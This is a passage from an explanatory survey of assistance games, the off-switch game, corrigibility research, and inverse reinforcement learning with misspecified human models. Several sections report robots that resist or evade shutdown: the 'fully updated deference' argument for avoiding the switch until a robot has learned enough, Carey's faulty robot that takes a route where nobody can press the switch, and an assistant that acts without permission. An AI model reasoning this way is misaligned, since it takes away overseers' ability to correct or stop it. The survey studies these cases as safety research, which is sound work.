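- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −12. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

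The same reasoning works for any belief. With a rational person, deferring is worth U when U is positive and 0 when it isn't, which is the larger of U and 0. That is never less than U, so deferring is at least as good as acting, whatever U turns out to be. It is also never less than 0, so deferring is at least as good as switching off. Since this holds for every possible U, it also holds on average:

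average of max(U, 0) ≥ the larger of (average of U) and 0

Deferring is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. In the example, deferring yields 4.8 more than acting on average, because the person prevents a loss of 12 in 40% of cases.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a general result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here, the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. If a coin toss controlled the switch instead, deferring would be worth only half of 1.2, and the robot would do better to act.

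A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person. If it is sure the action is worth 10, deferring to a perfectly rational person is also worth 10. But if the person might stop the action by mistake, the robot does better by acting without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that traditional agents are in this position because they take their reward function for granted.

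### When the person makes mistakes

People are not perfectly rational, and some shouldn't control the off switch at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

If the person in the example decides wrongly with probability e, then:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

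With e = 0.1, deferring is worth 4.92, still far more than acting. Acting becomes better once e exceeds 4.8 ÷ 10.8, or about 0.44. A more confident robot will defer only if the person makes far fewer mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 9.78 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.02e, so it will act if the person is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For such a person, and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula:

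advantage of deferring = σ² × (average rise in the chance of permission per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The first term is large if the robot is very unsure and the person's decisions depend closely on U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it just as often, but at random. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues extended the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

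A designer could try to make the robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but it would then be worse at choosing what to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that asking carries no penalty and happens only once. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that minor changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that resists correction. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. With a perfectly rational person, the first robot in the example would ask as long as the penalty for asking was less than 4.8 points, but the one that was 99% sure would ask only if the penalty was less than 0.12.

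In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate the person's rewards from signals. The paper proves that the robot never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational. If the person isn't, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those rewards, and even then uncertainty may not be enough.

### Obeying an order or inferring its purpose

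Switching a robot off is one of many orders a person might give. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's reward function from all the orders so far, then does whatever is best under that function.

Suppose a person tells the robot every evening which of two racks to put the bottles in. The person always prefers the same rack by 1 point but, with β = 1, names it only 73% of the time, so a robot that always obeys is right 73% of the time. A robot that initially considers both racks equally likely to be the preferred one, and follows the majority of the orders so far, is right 82% of the time on the third evening. To do so, it has to disobey the third order if the first two both named the other rack.

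Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers what a person wants as well as possible does at least as well, on average, as one that simply obeys. It follows every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. A less rational person can eventually gain more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are weaker evidence.

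All of this assumes the robot knows which features the person cares about. Suppose someone orders the robot to carry a leaking bottle the long way round because the short path passes over a laptop. If the robot has no feature for laptops and assumes nobody likes extra distance, no weights can explain the order. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and carries the bottle over the laptop.

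In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct features and still did better than the obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

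They also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot infers the weights that make the orders most probable, ignoring its initial belief. If it has the right features, some set of weights will nearly always explain a single order. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the weights inferred from each one alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If they often wouldn't have, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one using ordinary inference when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

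### After the robot has learned everything it can

Deferring helps the robot because the person knows something that the robot doesn't. According to *updated deference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a sufficiently intelligent robot would do better to avoid shutdown, learn what it can from people, and then act on what it has learned. A robot that expects to learn enough later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now, which the essay calls the problem of fully updated deference.

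Suppose the robot in the example could disable its switch, learn U by studying the person, and then decide for itself. If studying the person subtracted c points, this would be worth 6 − c. Deferring is worth 4.92 when the person is wrong 10% of the time, so the robot would disable its switch if c were below 1.08. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could lead a robot to do this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such sources as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

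If the robot learns U, the person loses little when it stops deferring. The danger is that it learns something else. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so instead of letting people take over, it asks them, learns that the answer is red, and makes red paperclips.

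*updated deference* considers several ways to keep the robot deferring to people. Designers could make the robot believe that it can't learn the true objective by watching people. But it only has a reason to defer if people's behaviour depends on that objective, in which case it can learn from watching them. Designers could instead make people's behaviour ambiguous, so that their actions serve all the remaining possible objectives fairly well. A more capable robot could then probably serve all of them better itself. If no evidence could ever show which objective is true, the robot would maximise the average of the possible objectives, as if it had been certain of that average from the start.

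Russell replied to the blog post that the AI would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper, because it starts with a weak initial belief and converges only gradually. He also defended giving a machine a method for learning values instead of the values themselves. He argued that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but writing an algorithm that finds it is real progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that a correct method would be progress, but objected that a robot with an incorrect method would learn the wrong objective and then have no reason to accept shutdown.

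The two sides are partly describing different robots. If a robot's initial belief includes the true reward function and it interprets the evidence correctly, it will stop deferring only when it no longer needs correction. If either condition fails, learning can make the robot more confident in the wrong reward function. It would then have the least reason to let people switch it off when they most need to.

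### Errors in the robot's own design

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a simple programming error can remove the incentive to defer. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 to half of the people it might serve and −50 to the other half. The robot doesn't know which kind of person it is serving.

One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about the person, but it prefers the risky action in both cases, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the robot also rates both values above shutting down. In 5% of all cases, a faulty robot serves someone who loses 50 points, which reduces the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative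 whatever orders people give.

The proof about deference is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose beliefs rule out the truth. Carey argues that to be protected against every such error, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning about so many possibilities is intractable.

He then considers a robot that has to shut down when told to. The person can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys. This is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which nobody can press the switch, it will take that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing makes it indifferent to the switch, but then the slightest benefit from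 avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, will make it do so.

Milli and colleagues' check for missing features may not catch such faults either. If a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, it will appear to predict the person's choices perfectly, then repeat the bad action once the trial period is over. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify even if the rest of the system contains errors. He thinks researchers could use assistance games to design a suitable robot, as long as the robot also has no incentive to remove or bypass the module.

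### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant may do better by not deferring to a person, even one who is perfectly rational and shares its objective.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant has code that may do it. Only the person knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

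| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code. They do best to let it run on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the person still refuses on version 1.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

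The assistant could fix this by telling the person what kind of code it has. The person could then make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best policies if the assistant can communicate everything it observes. But partial remedies can make the assistant defer less. In some games they construct, an assistant that always defers would almost never defer if it could send one more kind of message. In another version of the file example, the assistant defers less when the person knows the full version number than when they know only its first digit.

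The assistant's best policy, which by definition gives the person the highest average payoff, sometimes has it act without permission. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still matter because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. They also say they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

Some researchers want to require robots to defer to people whether or not deferring helps with the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on what the robot is doing. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness and low impact strictly above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them. He claims to prove that a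 robot with this ranking is corrigible in Garber and colleagues' game. A robot that always waited would lose 0.75 points in the file example unless it could tell the person about the code. The approach also depends on engineers implementing the higher-ranked goals correctly, an assumption of the kind Carey warns about.

### Would real systems behave like this?

The off-switch theorem applies to a robot that assigns probabilities to the person's possible reward functions, treats the person's decisions as evidence about them, and chooses the option with the highest expected reward. Such a robot has a reason to defer under the stated conditions, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to build one. Milli and colleagues' results also come from proofs and simulations, with no human participants.

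Developers train most current AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its results. The Astral Codex Ten post argues that this process has no natural way to build in uncertainty about human preferences. A system may produce text expressing doubt about what its user wants without using any probabilities about the user's preferences to decide whether to accept shutdown.

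Russell objected that this applies only to deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with methods that are easier to program, citing AlphaZero, a game-playing program that uses conventional search. Yudkowsky accepted that such programs appear to pursue simple goals in environments their programmers fully understand, such as board games, but said nobody knew how to give one a goal about objects in the outside world rather than about the images from a webcam. Neither offered measurements to support his position.

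A system trained in another way might still let people switch it off, for example because its training rewarded compliance. But the theorem would not explain that behavior, and it doesn't guarantee that the system would keep complying in situations unlike those it was trained on.

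## What goes wrong when the robot misreads how people behave?

A robot that overestimates how careful a person is becomes too sure of their goal. In the two-bottle example, if it assumes β = 3 when the true value is 1, one slip makes it 95% sure of the wrong bottle, instead of 73%.

If the robot acts as soon as it is 95% sure, it will act after a single reach and be wrong 27% of the time. With the correct β, it would wait until one bottle led by three reaches and be wrong 5% of the time. An overconfident robot also gives too little weight to what it already knew. Suppose the person had asked for the right-hand bottle, so the robot gave the left one a starting probability of 0.10. One mistaken reach to the left would raise that probability to 0.23 with β = 1, but to 0.69 with β = 3.

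When a robot's model of a person doesn't match how the person really behaves, researchers call the model misspecified. In this case, watching for longer solves the problem, because the person reaches for the bottle they want more often than for the other one. But longer observation doesn't correct every mistake. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A robot that assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A robot that assumes people overvalue the near future might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write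 it again.

### What a person wants and how they err

A robot that tries to learn both what a person wants and how they err can't separate the two from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the policy, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same one.

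Suppose a person always takes the left bottle. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for the left bottle | Reward for the right bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the bottle worth most | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the bottle worth least | −1 | 0 |
| Habit: takes the left bottle regardless | 0 | 0 |

A robot that believes the person is rational will hand them the left bottle, and one that believes they are anti-rational will hand them the right one. Rearranging the room can resolve other ambiguities about rewards, but it can't show which of these beliefs is correct. If the bottles change places, a rational person and an anti-rational person with the opposite rewards will both still choose the same bottle in its new position.

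The rational and anti-rational explanations make the same predictions in every situation, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probability. If the robot initially considers rationality 99 times as likely as anti-rationality, and has no opinion about the bottles, the ratio will still be 99 to 1 after a thousand evenings, so the robot's preference for rationality comes entirely from its designer.

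Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. The robot also cannot choose a policy that is safe under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best one. Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

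### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Such a program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

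The policy becomes a complete explanation if we add only that the person gets 1 point for doing whatever they do, and always takes the action that earns the most points immediately. This explanation is about as short as possible, but it is useless for working out what the person wants. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so the exact opposite of the correct explanation is about as simple as the correct one.

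The correct explanation is probably much longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim about length is a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write.

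They conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Inverse reinforcement learning has always relied on the normative assumption that people act optimally, or rationally with some noise. That assumption is never exactly true, so it matters how wrong it can be before the robot draws the wrong conclusions.

### Which errors are harmless?

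Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a robot that has unlimited data but the wrong model of the person. They tested whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

An error in β passes both tests because it only rescales the inferred rewards. A robot that assumes β = 3 when the true value is 1 will infer rewards a third of their true size but still rank all policies in the same order.

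The noisily rational model fails the stricter test for every other kind of error. It passes the weaker test as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The assumption that people act optimally is not robust to any error, which supports the use of the noisily rational model in later work.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. Suppose a person can have a snack worth 3 points now or a meal worth 10 points two steps later. Their discount factor is 0.5, so the meal counts for 2.5 points and the snack is better by 0.5. With β = 1, they take the snack 62% of the time. A robot that knows β and the value of the snack, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, will infer from these choices that the meal is worth 2.5 ÷ 0.81, or about 3.1 points. If the meal is only one step away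 next time, the robot will value it at 2.8 and bring the snack, although the person would value the meal at 5.

Skalse and Abate found this surprising because researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Their tests require an exact match, but they expect a nearly correct discount factor to lead to similar policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives exact conditions for the errors that a wider class of models will tolerate. It also argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of misspecification.

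In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people are noisily rational reduced the accuracy of the robot's inferences far more than people's biases themselves did. Some biases made rewards easier to infer when the robot knew about them. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further away. The robot wrongly concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

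### When small errors become large

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how the size of the error in the model affects the size of the error in the inferred reward. They measure the first by comparing how often the person takes each action with how often the model expects it:

model error = average of log(person's probability of the action ÷ model's probability of the action)

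The average is over the actions the person takes. For a person with β = 1 choosing between two reaches, a model with β = 3 has an error of 0.27, and one with β = 1.2 has an error of 0.004.

Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model of human behavior can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose people set a dial somewhere between 0 and 1, and those who want it near 0 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose settings within one particular sliver near 1. If the sliver covers a trillionth of the dial's range, they land in it only about once in a thousand tries, so the model is almost perfect. But a robot whose only demonstration falls in the sliver will conclude that the person wants the dial near 1.

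This example requires a quirk at exactly the settings the robot happens to see, which is unlikely in practice. Hong and colleagues' second result rules out such quirks by assuming that the log of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward weights change. Roughly, this means that an action that has become less attractive as a weight increases can't become more attractive again as it increases further. Under this assumption:

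average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × model error

The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the weights. Halving the model error halves the limit on the reward error, so better models of people should lead to better inferences. The assumption fails in some cases, including a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe.

They also derive a limit on the model error caused by a wrong discount factor, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 50. The theorem therefore shows that the error shrinks as the discount factors get closer, but it is of little use for predicting the error's size.

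In experiments on simulated grids, some demonstrators were short-sighted and others underestimated how often their moves would fail. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, some simulated players misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In every case, small errors in the robot's model of the person's behavior led to small errors in the reward it inferred.

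Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a network to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the robot's model of the human from near-perfect play towards this policy, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to infer, and the researchers moved its model directly towards the true policy, a direction that scientists don't know when they try to improve a model of people.

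### Learning how people err

Shah and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn people's biases from data. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the robot knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

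The demonstrators were simulated agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or penalty. One agent planned perfectly, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or inconsistent over time. Each also had a noisy version. The scores below are the percentage of the maximum reward that a robot could collect by using the rewards it had inferred, averaged from Shah and colleagues' published results:

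| Robot's method | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal planning | 87 | 47 |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75 | 85 |
| Learn the biases, with some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learn the biases, starting from optimal planning | 87 | 86 |
| Learn the biases, with neither kind of help | 3 | 3 |
| Use an exact planning formula instead of a network | 96 | 48 |

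Learning the biases worked about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, or slightly better. It failed completely without any assumption about rewards or rationality, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would suggest.

Shah and colleagues conclude that a robot loses more by planning with an imprecise network than it gains by learning biases. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. With noisy demonstrators, learning the biases worked far better than using the exact formula, although an exact method designed for noise might have worked better still. They didn't test any method on real people, whose biases may also differ between tasks.

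A simpler fix is to keep the noisily rational formula and estimate β for each person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares this with always assuming β = 1 and with knowing the bias exactly. A lower β makes the robot draw more cautious conclusions from a biased person's actions, but it doesn't show which way the person errs. For example, the robot couldn't learn from β that optimism caused the missed deadline.

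### Noticing that no goal fits

A robot can also treat surprising behaviour as a sign that its model is wrong. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a small drone flying near a person on foot. The drone predicts that the person will walk straight to a known goal, but the person may step around a coffee spill that the drone can't see. Fisac and colleagues therefore interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model, and the drone updates its belief about β after every step.

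Suppose the goal is 3 metres ahead, and the person can take a one-metre step forwards, backwards, left or right. The drone starts by giving β = 10 and β = 0.05 equal probability. If the person steps forwards, the probability of β = 10 rises to 79%. If they step sideways, the walk becomes 1.16 metres longer, which someone with β = 10 would almost never choose, so the probability of β = 0.05 rises above 99.9%. The drone then predicts that the next step could be in almost any direction, and keeps further away. The probability of β = 10 can recover later because the drone gradually gives less weight to old observations.

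The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When the drone's model was complete, adjusting β made little difference. When there was a spill, the drone that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, which came closer to people. When people walked to a goal the drone didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, the experiment couldn't show how people would react to the drone.

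Unlike the drone, which only has to avoid the person, a robot that is learning a task also has to decide how much to learn from behaviour it can't explain. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot keep a joint belief about β and the reward weights. They extend their 2018 method for learning from pushes to cover demonstrations too. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down to make it carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table.

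Suppose the person can push the arm left, right, up or down, and the robot considers only two explanations for a push. Either the person wants the arm further from a glass on the right, or they want it closer to a shelf on the right. A push to the left is worth 1 point to someone worried about the glass, and a push down is worth half a point because it moves the arm slightly away from the glass. A push to the right is worth 1 point to someone who wants the arm near the shelf. All other pushes are worth nothing.

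If the robot assumes β = 3, two pushes down make it 94% sure that the person is worried about the glass. If it instead starts by treating β = 3 and β = 0 as equally likely, the same pushes make it only 59% sure, and it gives β = 0 a probability of 80%. That high probability reflects how poorly both explanations fit the pushes, so the robot changes its behaviour less.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell from a low β whether it lacks a feature or the person is careless. A missing feature is harder to detect when the robot has a richer set of features, because some combination of weights will fit almost any single push. The robot then needs many varied pushes to tell that no combination fits them all. Their experiments covered only arm movements with a few features.

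A robot that detects the problem still doesn't know which feature is missing. It could ask the person whether height above the table matters, but only if someone has thought of that feature and the robot can measure it. Bobu and colleagues call for more research on how robots should ask for varied input and show people what they have learned. Habibian and colleagues' revealing questions are a step toward this because they helped people notice that a robot hadn't learned which cup to pick up.

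### How do people manage?

People work out each other's goals every day, and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their proof applies to people too. People must therefore share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. A machine with the same assumptions could probably infer goals about as well as people do.

It may be hard to write down the assumptions a robot needs to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can affect how people describe their values. A machine that copied one person's judgements would also copy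 the effects of that person's culture and of how the questions were phrased.

Designers can supply some assumptions directly, as Shah and colleagues did by starting from a model of optimal planning. They can also tell the machine what people wanted in some tasks, or give it people's judgements about when others have made mistakes. These judgements help only if the machine treats them as evidence about what people want, which is another assumption that behaviour can't confirm.

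Examining how the person reaches a decision could provide further evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, but he is betting as if his is even stronger. She stays in the game. She may want to win his money and think, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. Her decision fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites.

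An observer could tell which explanation was right if they could see whether Alice based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but they would first need to know which parts of her decision process represented the cards and which represented Bob. In practice, a person would watch how Alice plays when she knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting those games already depends on assumptions people share.

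## How did goal inference enter the training of learning systems?

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed that machines should serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The robot in an assistance game is such a machine. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, note that Russell thinks these games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

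Developers now train many AI systems on people's judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between a system's outputs, then train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. RLHF is older than Russell's book. Its reward model uses the same noisily rational formula as his proposal, but that doesn't show that RLHF came from the proposal.

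### A written reward is also evidence

Most of the robots described so far infer rewards from what people do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same inference to a reward function that someone has written down. Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, so it shows what they want in those situations but may show nothing about what they want in others.

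In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only dirt paths and lawns, and writes a reward function for those. The robot then comes across lava. If it takes the reward function literally, it may drive in, because the function has no penalty for lava. But a function with a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on dirt and grass, so the engineer's choice is not evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

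Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer as noisily rational:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

"Training" means the situations the designer had in mind, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The robot uses this formula in Bayes' rule to work out what the true reward might be.

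Suppose the designer of the table-clearing robot penalises distance but writes no penalty for passing close to a wine glass. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.50 to a true penalty of 0 points and 0.50 to one of 5 points. If the designer had only tables without glasses in mind, the written reward works equally well whichever penalty is true, so the probability of a 5-point penalty stays at 0.50.

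Now suppose the designer did have a glass in mind, and the robot had to choose between the straight path past it and a detour that loses 3 points. The designer could have written a penalty of 0 or 5 points for the straight path. With β = 1, a designer who objected to that path would have written 0 with probability e⁻⁵ ÷ (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 0.12, while one who didn't object would have written 0 with probability 0.95. If the designer wrote 0, the probability that the true penalty is 5 points therefore falls to 0.11.

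Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If both penalties are equally likely, going past the glass loses 2.5 points on average and the detour loses 3, so a robot that maximises expected reward still goes past the glass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward function it considers plausible. It could lose 5 points on the straight path but would lose 3 on the detour either way, so it takes the detour.

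The tests of inverse reward design used simulated grids. The training maps had only dirt, grass and targets, but about 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design avoided the lava much more reliably than robots that took the written reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label the terrain, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

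In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good things that the designer didn't foresee, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. They simulated the designers in their experiments, so the results don't show what mistakes real designers make. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting them write a separate reward function for each environment. The robot treats these functions as evidence about a single true reward.

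### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a robot can interpret many other kinds of behaviour in the same way. It needs to know which options the person had, and what robot behaviour each option stands for. It can then use one formula for all of them:

P(choice | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the behaviour the choice stands for) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the options

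| What the person does | Options | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory they showed |
| Compares two trajectories | Those two trajectories | The one they picked |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have made | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on |
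| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any trajectory that fits the instruction |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function they could have written | What the robot does under it in training |

Suppose someone switches the robot off just before its arm passes a wine glass. Continuing would have been worth 4 points to a person who doesn't mind the arm passing the glass and −1 to a person who does, and stopping is worth 0 to either. With β = 1, the first person would switch the robot off with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.73. If the robot started with equal probabilities for the two, the switch-off raises the probability that the person minds to 98%, and the robot can keep away from glasses in future.

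The options a person had matter because they show what the person decided not to do. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. For example, it shouldn't take inaction as approval if the person couldn't reach the off switch.

A robot that learns from several kinds of feedback can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also choose which kind to ask for by comparing how much information it expects from each. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. A person's choice of feedback can also be informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have pushed its arm probably thinks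 a push wouldn't be enough.

### Where the comparison model came from

RLHF uses the formula for comparisons, with β = 1:

P(first output preferred) = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, which for a language model are usually two answers to the same prompt. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change how well the model fits those choices.

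*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the method, traces the formula to the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, each item has a strength p, and a judge prefers the first of two items with probability p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂). Replacing each p with eʳ gives the formula above. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, nearly half a century before Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning.

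Christiano, Leike and colleagues made learning from comparisons work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They credit the formula to Bradley and Terry and to the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. They say their basic approach follows Riad Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) and their way of asking for comparisons closely follows Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012). They mention inverse reinforcement learning mainly as an alternative that is hard to use when people can't demonstrate the task.

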